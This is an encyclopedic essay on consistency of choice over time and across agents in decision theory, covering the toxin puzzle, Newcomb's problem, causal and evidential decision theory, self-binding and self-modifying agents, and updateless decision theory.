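# Consistency across agents and times in decision theory

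## What is consistency between choices, and why might it fail?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Much of it treats one choice at a time. Problems of consistency arise when several choices each look right individually but have a bad result together. This can happen when a person acts now and again later, or when two people act without being able to consult each other.

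The philosopher Gregory Kavka published an example in 1983, the toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) quotes at length. In a version condensed into a single day, a billionaire puts a vial of toxin in front of a woman. Drinking it would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars if, at noon, she intends to drink it that evening. The money would arrive hours before the evening, and she would keep it whether or not she drank. The rules forbid hypnotists and side bets. In the morning, the plan of intending to drink and then drinking looks good to her, because she would get a million dollars for one day of illness. By evening, drinking looks pointless, because it can no longer affect whether she gets the money and would only make her ill.

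Her values are the same at both hours, and nothing unexpected happens in between. In the morning she can already foresee that she will refuse to drink, and someone who is sure she won't drink can hardly intend to, so she probably never gets the money. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, two philosophers who defend sticking to good plans, hold that she should drink, because the way of deliberating that leads her to drink also serves her best. Others find that conclusion so counterintuitive that they count it against the view.

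### Trees, plans and beliefs

Decision theorists draw such problems as trees, which start from one point and branch wherever the agent has a choice or the world settles something she did not know. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) assigns each choice in the tree a decision point, which consists of the agent's beliefs, desires and available acts at that moment. A plan, or policy, is a rule she fixes in advance that specifies an act for every choice she might face.

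Her beliefs come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, represented as a probability, and a utility is a number for how much she values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if she performs the act:

EU(A) = Σ Cr(S if A) × U(A and S)

where S runs over the possible states of the world. The small word "if" hides a dispute. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are two readings of it, and they part company in Newcomb's problem below.

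Credences also have to change as evidence comes in. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, an agent who learns E should set her new credence in H equal to her old credence in H given E, which is her old credence in H and E together divided by her old credence in E. Someone who gives 40 per cent to dark clouds, and 30 per cent to dark clouds with rain, should give 75 per cent to rain once she sees the clouds.

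Dynamic consistency is agreement between making plans and carrying them out. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz calls a plan choosable if the agent could rationally settle on it in advance, sure that she would follow it. He calls it implementable if, at each choice point, she could rationally do what the plan prescribes there. Dynamic consistency requires that a plan be choosable exactly when it is implementable. This means that an agent can rationally carry out any plan she could rationally choose, and that a series of individually rational acts never adds up to a plan she could not rationally have chosen. Schwarz would expect this only of an agent whose basic desires don't change, who conditionalizes and knows that she does, and who knows that she will choose rationally later.

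The last condition excludes cases of weakness of will. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking but expects to give in once there. She does better to stay at home because she won't follow the plan of going and staying sober, not because any decision rule evaluates that plan differently at different times.

A more popular formulation in the literature asks for less: if a plan is choosable at the start, the rest of it must be choosable at any later point once the agent has carried out the earlier parts. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, doubts that this is the right test. If carrying out the earlier parts was already irrational, it is hard to see why her attitude to the remainder should stay stable. (Economists and philosophers also state related requirements as conditions on preferences over plans.)

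The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the story of Ulysses to compare ways of choosing when an agent expects that she won't want to carry out her plan. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and then sail home, but he knows that once he hears them he will want to stay. A myopic chooser ignores her later choices and takes whichever path looks best now, so a myopic Ulysses sails to the Sirens unrestrained and never leaves their island. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do at each later point and works backwards, ruling out the paths she won't follow. A sophisticated Ulysses therefore has his crew tie him to the mast, and he reaches home, though with some loss of dignity. A resolute chooser keeps to the plan she judged best at the outset, even when a fresh look would favour something else, so she drinks the toxin in the toxin puzzle.

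Most of the literature takes sophistication as the norm for rational agents, and the resolute alternative faces a real difficulty. If the woman with the vial prefers, all things considered, not to drink, it is unclear what it would mean for her to choose to drink. If she drinks because she cares about honouring her own resolutions, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and she is acting on her preferences after all.

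### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known test case for the meaning of "if", and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophy in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone.

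| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of EDT reads "the probability of S if A" as her credence in S conditional on her performing A. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works the sum for someone who is 95 per cent confident in the prediction and whose utility rises in step with money:

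- One box: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000
- Both boxes: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

She takes one box. The predictor need not be nearly that good, either. With these payoffs anything above 50.05 per cent is enough.

A follower of CDT counts only what her act can bring about. The box is already full or empty, so her credence that it is full, call it *p*, is the same number in both rows:

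- One box: *p* × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: *p* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000 = *p* × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by exactly 1,000, whatever *p* is. Schwarz illustrates the appeal of this reasoning by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would be better for the agent. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent can follow that advice without looking at the signal, or even without having the friend.

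One-boxers answer that they have their millions and two-boxers mostly don't. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, David Lewis (1981) discussed this reply and still defended taking both boxes. He argued that the agent's choice doesn't affect whether she gets the million, so taking one box would only leave her a thousand poorer. Schwarz compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer on average than economy passengers, though nobody gets rich by flying business class. On this view, one-boxers were given better options but took slightly less than they could have. Philosophers still disagree about who is right after more than fifty years.

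Newcomb's problem raises a question of consistency over time when the agent can plan before the prediction is made. Suppose the predictor studies her and fills the boxes at noon, and she chooses at six. In the morning both theories favour the plan of taking one box, since the predictor may detect that she has settled on it and put the million in. Schwarz remarks that it is uncontroversial that someone who can commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. An agent able to rewrite its own decision rule would have the same reason to do that before noon. At six, however, a follower of CDT takes both boxes, because nothing she does then can change what happened at noon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lets her accept both verdicts by holding that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing itself is irrational.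 This position is coherent, but it accepts that the rational act at six departs from the plan that was rational in the morning.

### Where the conflict comes from

Some conflicts between plan and act occur because the agent's desires change, as Ulysses' do when he hears the Sirens' song. A more common case is a person who plans to save for retirement but spends the contribution each month. She discounts the future in such a way that she prefers a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one when both are far off, but reverses that preference when the smaller one is close. Meacham does not count such cases against a decision rule. If an agent now cares about everyone's happiness but expects to care only about money in ten years, any sensible rule will give her reason to distrust what she will do then.

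New information also changes what looks best, though ordinarily it does no damage, and it is worth seeing why. Suppose that the agent will learn exactly one of E₁, E₂ and so on, and that her plan assigns an act aᵢ to each. The plan's expected utility is

Σ Cr(Eᵢ) × EU(aᵢ given Eᵢ)

The agent maximizes this sum by maximizing each term. If she conditionalizes, she maximizes the term for whatever evidence she receives. Her choice then agrees with her plan because the plan already included the best response to each possible piece of evidence.

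The reasoning needs two things, one of which is conditionalization, the rule that an agent updates her credences by conditioning on what she learns. If an agent knows that a coin landed heads but will have forgotten it by the time she can bet, she approves now of a bet that she may later decline. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that an agent who plans to revise her credences other than by conditionalization will, in specially contrived sequences of choices, pick a strategy that is certain to be worse by her own standards than another she could have followed.

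The other requirement is that the probabilities of the evidence do not depend on the plan, and this fails when the evidence depends on a predictor. Schwarz sets an exercise in which the predictor threatens to show the agent what is in the opaque box before she chooses, unless she pays £100,000. A follower of EDT pays. Once she had seen the contents, even EDT would value taking both boxes at £1,000 more, so she would take both, and a good predictor would have expected that. If the 95 per cent figure carries over, looking is worth about £51,000 to her and paying about £850,000. Before looking, she would gladly plan to take one box whatever she saw, but she would drop that plan once she saw the contents. So EDT is dynamically inconsistent in this case, although it is not in the clock version.

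The remaining conflicts depend on what the agent believes her act influences, and they can arise even when her desires stay the same and she learns nothing new. Arif Ahmed, a critic of CDT, devised a case that Schwarz calls Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box holds $100 only if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone. After choosing, and before anyone opens the box, she must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. If she bets that it was accurate, she wins $25 if right and loses $75 if wrong; if she bets that it was inaccurate, she wins $75 if right and loses $25 if wrong.

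| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

When the rows are compared as whole plans, taking one box and betting "accurate" does worse in both columns than taking both and betting "inaccurate". Taking both and betting "accurate" does worse in both columns than taking one and betting "inaccurate". A causal planner would therefore never bet on accuracy. But by the time she bets, she has already chosen her boxes and is almost certain that the predictor foresaw her choice, so she bets on accuracy.

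Ahmed concludes that defenders of CDT can no longer use their best argument. Two-boxers appeal to the principle that an agent should not choose an act if she knows of a specific alternative that would leave her better off, but they knowingly violate it here when it is applied to a sequence of acts. Schwarz replies that the principle applies only to making the most of one's present situation. The table of plans treats both acts as under the agent's control at once, but she controls only one at each stage.

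Schwarz also gives a variant in which planning does worse. The agent can now toss a fair coin to pick the boxes, and the predictor can foresee that she will toss it but not how it will land. The only plan she could rationally settle on is to toss the coin and bet "inaccurate", which earns her $75 on average. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, the agent settles on the best of the options that still look optimal once she has chosen them, and she can expect $125 by going step by step. The case is odd because the extra control makes it more likely that the predictor has left her an empty box, but it gives us a reason not to assume that the planner's view must be the better one to act on.

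### Other people

Schwarz's defence relies on the idea that an agent should treat her own future acts as she would treat someone else's. This comparison leads to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners, held apart, can each confess or stay silent. If both confess, they serve five years each, and if both stay silent, they serve one year each. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so two followers of CDT both confess and serve five years when they could each have served one.

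Suppose now that each prisoner is 80 per cent confident that the other will decide as she does. If each year in prison counts as −1, a follower of EDT calculates the expected value of confessing as 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4 and that of silence as 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4, so she stays silent. A follower of CDT confesses as before, because her silence would be evidence that the other prisoner stays silent but would not cause it. The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the predictor's.

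A plan drawn up for the pair would have both prisoners stay silent, but each CDT prisoner would break it when her turn came, much as the woman with the vial breaks hers. The prisoners, however, want different things, each her own early release, while the woman wants the same thing in the morning and the evening and has the same bank account. It is plausible that her morning plan binds her and the prisoners' joint plan does not bind them, but this too would need an argument. In both cases, the argument would have to establish whether authority over a choice belongs to the standpoint from which the plan looks best or the one from which somebody has to act.

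## What does an agent gain and lose by binding itself from a given moment on?

An agent that can bind itself can give its present standpoint authority over a later choice by making a course of action irrevocable, even if no one has settled which standpoint should have that authority. Meacham distinguishes two ways of picturing this ability. The agent might have extra willpower, so that it carries out whatever it plans, or extra options, so that at each choice point it can pick a complete strategy and go straight to the outcome that following the strategy would have produced. Only the extra options help followers of CDT or EDT. Someone who always chooses as CDT requires will never carry out a plan that conflicts with CDT, however strong her will.

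Schwarz observes that when a person binds herself to take one box, she turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan and no longer makes decisions based on its own information and goals. If she follows CDT, what she gains in return depends on when and where she binds herself.

### The rule a causal agent would write

Much of the discussion concerns programs, because a program might bind itself by rewriting its own code. "Son of CDT" is the usual name for the rule a CDT agent would write for itself or for a successor it builds. The rule can be pictured as a table with an act for every situation the successor might meet. The CDT agent fills each entry with the act that has the highest causal expected utility at the moment of writing.

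Suppose the agent can rewrite its code at 7 am and will face Newcomb's problem at noon. A predictor scans the code at either 6 am or 8 am, fills the opaque box accordingly, and is right 99 per cent of the time in both cases. To be that reliable at 6 am, the predictor has to work out what the agent will write an hour later. By noon the agent will know when the scan took place, so its new code can contain a separate instruction for each case.

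At 8 am the predictor will read the new code, which means that what the agent writes affects what goes into the box:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

For this case the agent writes an instruction to take one box, and its reasons are entirely causal.

Nothing the agent writes at 7 am can change what the predictor saw at 6 am, so for the earlier scan it treats the contents of the box as fixed. As in the original problem, taking both boxes yields 1,000 more however likely the million is to be there, so the agent writes an instruction to take both. An agent that knows how it reasons will put the chance of the million at about 1 per cent. It therefore expects about 11,000 from taking both boxes and about 10,000 from taking only one.

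Average winnings look like this:

| Rule at noon | Scan at 6 am | Scan at 8 am |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CDT, never rewritten | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Son of CDT, written at 7 am | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| One box in both cases | $990,000 | $990,000 |

An agent that rewrites itself gains $979,000 on average if it is scanned afterward and nothing if it was scanned before. If the two cases are equally common, son of CDT averages $500,500, about half of what a consistent one-boxer earns.

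People who have worked through the example disagree about whether CDT gives the agent any motive to write the exception for the earlier scan. One side argued that the agent at 7 am is choosing between pieces of code, not boxes, and that a good predictor at 6 am already foresees which piece it will pick, so a plain instruction to take one box would bring in the million either way. The other side replied that a causal agent can't reason like this, because it sees the exception as bringing in an extra $1,000 at no cost. If it took "the predictor knows what I am about to write" as a reason to write something else, it would have been a one-boxer from the start.

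The second side seems right about CDT as philosophers usually define it, but the disagreement also arose partly because CDT in its usual form has no account of self-modification. Someone has to specify whether the agent dictates each of its successor's decisions or only picks a general algorithm. An agent that can dictate each decision will write the exception. An agent that has to choose a single instruction for both scans risks losing $1,000 in one case to gain $979,000 in the other, so it will write "always take one box" if it assigns the later scan a probability above about 1 in 980.

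### A boundary in causation

The boundary depends on causation, not clock time. Suppose that the predictor copies the agent's code at 6 am and makes its prediction from that copy at 8 am. The prediction comes an hour after the rewriting, but the rewriting had no influence on it, so son of CDT takes both boxes. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work, the successor acts as if it controlled the things that correlate with its choices, but only those causally downstream of its own creation.

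When a CDT agent binds itself, its location can matter as well as the time, because distance can have the same effect as an early scan. Light takes about eight minutes to travel from the Earth to the Sun. If the agent rewrites itself on Earth at 7:00, and a predictor on a station near the Sun fills the box at 7:05 using what it learned about the agent the day before, no signal from the rewrite can reach the predictor in time. The successor will therefore take both boxes from that predictor. If the agent had instead rewritten itself on the station at 7:00, and the predictor had read the new code before filling the box, the successor would take only one.

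An agent who can bind herself earlier can influence more predictions, but still not those made before she had the chance to bind herself. Meacham describes a predictor that makes its prediction before the agent is born. Binding can never influence that prediction, so even a CDT follower with unlimited power to bind herself takes both boxes and ends up with a thousand dollars. Her misfortune can't be blamed on an inability to bind herself, which is how some philosophers explain the misfortunes of such agents.

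EDT also has a boundary, but it depends on what the agent knows. If an EDT agent rewriting itself at 7 am has not learned whether the box was filled after the 6 am scan, it treats the instruction it writes as evidence. Writing "take one box" makes it 99 per cent confident that the box is full, so it writes one-boxing for both scans and averages $990,000 on each. But if a reliable friend looked into the box at 6:30 and told the agent what was there, no instruction would count as evidence about the contents, and the agent would write "take both" for that scan.

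Meacham considers the extreme case in which the agent's very first credences already include what is in the boxes. A binding EDT agent then takes both boxes and ends up poor. He denies that this is the same embarrassment that CDT faces in Newcomb's problem, which he thinks comes from expecting in advance that one-boxers will be richer and then taking both boxes anyway. An agent born with the information never expects one-boxers to be richer. One could object that the predictor's high objective chance of success still favours one-boxers. Meacham answers that an agent who doesn't know the chances loses through ignorance, while one who does know them has credences that don't match them, so she unsurprisingly does badly when judged by those chances.

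### Retro blackmail

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked whether a causal agent that could rewrite itself would end up with a satisfactory decision rule. They point out that such an agent would have reasons to repair its own way of choosing, so one might hope that its designers needn't get the rule right at the start.

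Soares and Fallenstein's first example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing. Before it is copied, a CDT agent will rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and the agent will get 2 instead of 1. If the two agents can rewrite themselves only after the copying, neither will, because each treats the other's decision as causally independent of its own, although they run the same code and will do the same thing. Soares and Fallenstein stress that the agent has the same preferences at both times. After the copying, it holds different things fixed when it works out what would happen if it acted differently.

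Retro blackmail exploits this. A wealthy artificial agent learns that an honest but unscrupulous researcher has a copy of its original source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million to have it deactivated. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent knows all this and can rewrite itself once before the researcher decides, and the researcher takes that into account.

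An agent that would use the opportunity to make itself refuse has nothing to fear, since the researcher can infer this from the original code and will leave the virus alone. A CDT agent reasons differently. The researcher is studying the original code, and nothing the agent does now can alter what that code implies:

- If the researcher concludes that the agent will refuse, no virus comes, and rewriting makes no difference.
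- If the researcher concludes that the agent will pay, the virus comes anyway. An agent that has made itself refuse then loses $150 million where it could have lost $100 million.

On this reasoning, rewriting itself can cost the agent $50 million and can never help, so the agent leaves itself as it is. The researcher foresees this, and the agent pays. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent certain that the version of itself in the researcher's analysis would not rewrite itself would pay up to $49 million to keep anyone from installing the repair. An earlier chance to rewrite itself wouldn't help either, even one before the researcher got the original code, because that code already exists and is what the researcher will read.

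The programmer who wrote the original code, by contrast, could have caused the researcher to find a program that refuses, so CDT would have recommended writing one. She and her program may have the same goals and both reason causally, yet they disagree about which code is best because they act at different times.

### Is the boundary arbitrary?

The case for the CDT agent is that writing code is an act, and one should judge an act by what it can affect. The 6 am scan and the stolen code are in the past, and the agent would be deceiving itself if it wrote instructions as though it could change them.

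Preston Greene (2018) wants to judge decision theories by how well their followers do, but even he would count only what happens after an agent can adopt the theory. *Success-First Decision Theories* compares the decision theorist with a pharmacist who tests the effects of a drug. If the prediction came before the agent's birth, comparing winnings would measure the efficacy of whatever produced the agent, which Greene calls an agent generator. That may be worth knowing, but on his view it has no bearing on whether the agent decides rationally.

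This protects CDT from the predictor who acts before birth. Whether it protects the 7 am boundary depends on what "can adopt" means. If the agent could not change its rule until 7 am, the earlier scan falls outside the experiment. If it could have adopted a different rule the day before, the experiment should have started then and included the scan.

Greene finds a related problem in older theories on which agents should follow plans made in the past. Gauthier once proposed that an agent should follow the plan that was best at some earlier time, but he did not specify the time. In Newcomb's problem, the agent should take one box if that time is before the prediction and two if it is after. McClennen's resolute chooser has a definite time, because she sets what Greene calls a temporal anchor whenever she makes a resolution. But if she first hears about the prediction when somebody offers her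 the boxes, she has no anchor and follows CDT. Son of CDT improves on this because an agent can write a general rule at 7 am without knowing which predictors it will meet.

The opposing objection is that 7 am is significant only because the agent got access to its code then. Arbital's entry calls it "a special moment of magical significance" for the successor. Any further agents the successor builds will inherit the same moment and will always care whether a predictor's knowledge of them derives from the first rewriting.

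The causal defence explains why the agent writes the exception at 7 am, but not why the agent should still follow that exception at noon. By then the 6 am and 8 am scans are both in the past, and the agent can affect neither. A plain CDT agent would take both boxes in either case, and an agent that went by the predictor's accuracy would take one in either case. Only an agent that defers to the 7 am standpoint has a reason to treat the two scans differently, and that reason doesn't come from the principle that an act should be judged by what it can affect.

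A defender of CDT can accept this and reply that the successor is a tool, so its settings need no more justification than an alarm clock's. This reply is coherent and has independent support. If someone rewarded agents for choosing whichever option came first in the alphabet, CDT would recommend writing an alphabetical rule, but nobody would conclude that alphabetical choice is rational. The defender must concede, however, that Son of CDT then answers only the question of what to build at 7 am and leaves open what it is rational to choose at noon.

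### Rules that recommend themselves

Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision method for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, to which one can apply the same method. Meacham makes the idea precise. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem, and a perspective is a pair of credences and utilities. A decision rule is self-recommending from a perspective if the strategies its followers would actually carry out are among those the rule ranks best from that perspective.

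No sensible rule could pass from every perspective, since an agent may expect to forget things, change her desires or give in to temptation. Meacham therefore considers only agents who believe they will update by conditionalization, keep the same utilities and almost certainly stick to the rule. Even so, EDT fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can see into both boxes, and CDT fails in Satan's apple, where an infinite series of individually sensible choices together lead to disaster. Both rules pass if the agents can also bind themselves.

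Richard Pettigrew (2023) argues in *On choosing how to choose* that a failure of this kind refutes a theory. He calls a theory self-undermining if it implies that using it is impermissible. If such a theory were correct, it would be impermissible to use it. But it can't be irrational for an ideal agent to use the correct account of rationality, so the theory is not correct. He prefers this test to arguments that someone who follows a theory would lose money in some specially chosen sequence of bets, because a tool that performs badly in one situation may make up for it in others. His test uses the theory's own standards to weigh the good cases against the bad.

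He proves that ordinary expected utility theory passes, in the form that Leonard Savage gave it in 1954, where the state of the world does not depend on what the agent chooses. In simplified form the proof runs as follows. The agent is unsure which decision problem D she will face. In each one, expected utility theory picks an option a_D whose expected utility is at least as high as that of the option b_D that a rival rule would pick. Weighting each problem by its probability preserves the inequality:

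Σ Pr(D) × EU(a_D) ≥ Σ Pr(D) × EU(b_D)

So she expects no rival to do better. The proof also assumes that the problem she will face is independent of the state of the world.

Other theories do worse, including Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which allows a cautious agent to give the better outcome of a gamble less weight than its probability, for instance by squaring the probability. Such an agent prefers a sure gain of 1 to an even chance of 3 or nothing, because she values the gamble at 0.5² × 3 = 0.75. In Pettigrew's example, a cautious agent of this kind rates different attitudes to risk as policies for a choice whose payoffs she does not yet know, and she rates several less cautious attitudes above her own.

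He also reported that nearly all the rules for agents with imprecise credences (ranges of probabilities in place of single numbers) undermine themselves. But in the later, peer-reviewed *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) find that the popular rules for such agents never straightforwardly undermine themselves, though they often require an agent to coordinate her choices across possible decision problems as an expected-utility maximizer would. Picking at random among the options that such a rule leaves open is often impermissible by the rule's own standard. Theories that accommodate risk still undermine themselves when an agent is uncertain in some ways about which decisions she will face.

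Pettigrew left CDT and EDT for future work, and his argument is less compelling for them. A causal decision theorist can say that using a theory may be irrational even if all its verdicts are correct, because someone else may react to one's using it. The predictor who scans at 8 am pays agents for the rule they run, in addition to whatever they get from the rule's later choices. This cannot happen in Savage's setting, because the states of the world do not depend on the agent's choices.

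As Pettigrew acknowledges, some theories also pass the test easily. A theory that permits every option permits its own use. Maximin, the rule of picking the option with the best worst case, also permits its own use if the agent might face a problem in which all the payoffs are as low as possible, because every rule then has the same worst case. Son of CDT is a more awkward example. An agent that runs it already does whatever looked best at 7 am, so she sees no advantage in further rewriting, yet she pays the retro blackmailer.

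### Agents that keep their rule

The choice of 7 am would stop mattering if agents could find a decision rule that gave them no reason to bind themselves. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is the main attempt at such a rule. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to, judging by its prior, before it made its observations.

Judging whole policies in this way isn't enough by itself. Soares and Fallenstein note that an updateless version of CDT would still pay the retro blackmailer, because it would treat the analysis of its original code as independent of its policy. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies a version that is closer to EDT and ranks a policy by expected utility conditional on the agent's having that policy. In the 7 am example, with a prior that reflects the predictor's accuracy, one-boxing then has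 an expected utility of 990,000 for both scans, and the agent has nothing to rewrite.

Demski and colleagues ask when such an agent would never strictly prefer to modify itself, a property they call tiling. They consider tiling a demanding condition of rationality and say that CDT fails it in Newcomb's problem. They present their results on two versions of the theory as mathematical sketches.

UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy in one step. The theorem that it never strictly prefers to modify itself needs only policy fairness, the assumption that a policy's value depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. For any policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it, so by fairness the two are equally good. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, since an environment could punish agents for keeping their decision rule.

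The proof is easy because a single calculation settles everything in advance, and no part of the agent has to trust another. Demski and colleagues find this unrealistic because a capable agent has to do new thinking in new situations, so its earlier self can't know exactly what its later self will do.

UDT 1.0 chooses its response to one observation at a time, which is more realistic but can leave its choices uncoordinated. Suppose that an agent must press a red or a green button twice. Between the presses, its memory of the first is erased and a message tells it that the next press is the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it assigns a probability above 2/3 to its other press being red, and treats that press as independent of this one, it expects more money from pressing red, although pressing green twice is the best policy.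 Such an agent would have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

The second theorem rules out the trap by assuming policy coordination. This means that whenever some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also rates each individual act in that policy at least as highly as the act it would otherwise take. Given this assumption and policy fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call the new assumption bold and unjustifiable, since it more or less requires the agent to believe that its own decisions are good.

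Their third theorem makes the agent reason about its own procedure, and it replaces the earlier assumptions with five others:

- Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't set off further modifications.
- Modifying a response is worth exactly as much as pretending to modify it while already having the response in question.
- The agent is certain that it chooses by UDT 1.0, though it need not know which acts this will lead to.
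- It is certain that the response that looks best when it considers one observation alone also belongs to the best pair of responses.
- If it knows only that its second response will be the one from the best pair, it expects to do at least as well as if it knew what that response was.

The proof compares a self-modification with the best the agent could do without it. Under the second assumption, the modification is worth no more than the best pair of responses. The agent can count on that value without knowing the second response, by the fifth assumption, and can be sure that UDT 1.0 will choose that response, by the third and fourth together. An ordinary act is therefore at least as good as any modification.

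Demski and colleagues admit that the limit on self-modification is severe, and they expect a better proof could relax it. They are more troubled by the fifth assumption, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. An agent with limited time to think would rarely know that about its own future choices.

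## Which decision problems make step-by-step choice costly?

A step-by-step chooser makes each decision when she comes to it, using her decision rule and what she then believes. We can measure what she loses this way by comparing what she can expect from deciding as she goes with what she would have got from following the plan that looked best before the first step. The agents below can make plans but cannot bind themselves to follow them, and some philosophers blame the agents' losses on that inability alone.

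An agent who chooses step by step can lose for four reasons. A predictor may have acted on a forecast that she can no longer influence. She may learn something between planning and acting. A choice may look wrong as soon as she settles on it. Or she may face a series of choices with no last step at which to stop. Sometimes only followers of CDT lose, sometimes only followers of EDT, and sometimes both.

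### Predictions out of causal reach

In Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT keep to the plan of taking one box, while followers of CDT abandon it once they can no longer affect the prediction. If the predictor is nearly perfect, followers of CDT end up with about $999,000 less. One-boxers ask them why they aren't rich if they are so smart, since they can foresee this loss as well as anyone.

Gibbard and Harper (1978) give the standard reply in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They argue that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays generously for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

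Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, accepted this reply for himself and asked whether one-boxers have to accept it too. They would if a good enough predictor could enrich irrational people whatever rationality turned out to be. To test this, he imagined a predictor that changes sides and announces that it will leave a million just when it expects the agent to do what EDT counts as irrational. There are three possibilities:

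- Taking one box is the irrational choice. An agent who trusts the announcement is then almost sure of the million if she takes one box and almost sure to miss it if she takes both. By EDT's standard that makes taking one box rational.
- Taking both boxes is the irrational choice. The same reasoning makes taking both rational.
- EDT ranks the two choices equally. Neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves a million, and taking both is better by a thousand after all.

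Each possibility contradicts itself, so no such predictor could exist. Announcing a large enough reward for an act makes that act rational by EDT's standard, so a follower of EDT can miss the reward only if it comes as a surprise. Two-boxers can't claim that the reward surprised them. Lewis concluded, with regret, that the debate was at a standoff, because the two sides can each consistently hold their own view of whether the one-boxers' millions prove anything.

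Meacham finds the standard reply unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent with itself. Persuading a one-boxer would require a case in which followers of EDT can also foresee ending up poor. Lewis's argument does not rule out such a case, because it concerns what the agent expects when she chooses. She might foresee the loss earlier and then learn something that changes what she does.

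### Information that arrives before the choice

Gibbard and Harper supplied a case of this kind by making both of Newcomb's boxes transparent. The agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses. Her behaviour can now depend on what she sees, which could make it impossible for the predictor to be right, so Meacham adds conditions to keep the case coherent. With a predictor that makes no avoidable mistakes, they work out like this:

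| What she would do | What the predictor can do | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever she sees | Correctly predict one box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes whatever she sees | Correctly predict both | $1,000 |
| Take one box if the million is there, both if it isn't | Make either prediction and be right | $1,000, because the predictor is stingy |
| Take both boxes if the million is there, one if it isn't | Make either prediction and be wrong | Nothing, because she may not play |

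She gets the million only if she would leave the thousand behind even after seeing that the other box was empty. Before she looks, she would choose to be such a person if she follows EDT, or if she follows CDT and the predictor has not yet examined her. Once she has looked, she takes both boxes under either theory, since that brings $1,000 more whatever she sees. The predictor foresees this and leaves the other box empty, so she ends up with about $999,000 less than the best plan would have brought her.

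When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he found that few of the one-boxers followed EDT. Many agreed, after some discussion, that their reasons for taking one box applied equally when both boxes were transparent. Their reasoning supported committing to one box, whereas EDT recommends taking both once the contents are visible.

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) traces the problem to the way EDT uses conditional probabilities. In his example, a small Newcomb problem, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, the other box holds $1, and the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. Before seeing the contents, a follower of EDT values taking only the opaque box at $9 and taking both at $2. She also knows that once she sees the contents, she will value taking both at $1 more than taking only the opaque box. Her present valuation therefore differs from the average of the valuations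 she expects to have later, even though only new evidence will change them. This can happen because the average of her future credences conditional on an act need not equal her present credence conditional on that act.

Arntzenius thinks that a rational agent's valuations should never shift in this foreseeable way. He compares her future self to a friend who started with the same beliefs and values, has since learned more, and may give advice but not reasons. Surely she should take the friend's advice. CDT respects this principle if the agent divides the possible situations finely enough, because it uses her unconditional credences about which situation is actual. If she updates by conditionalization, the expected value of her future credences equals her present credences.

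A one-boxer can resist the comparison. In Newcomb's problem, the friend would always advise taking both boxes, and people who follow such advice tend not to get the million. In the transparent case, followers of CDT satisfy the principle because they prefer both boxes at every point after the prediction, but this does not make them any richer.

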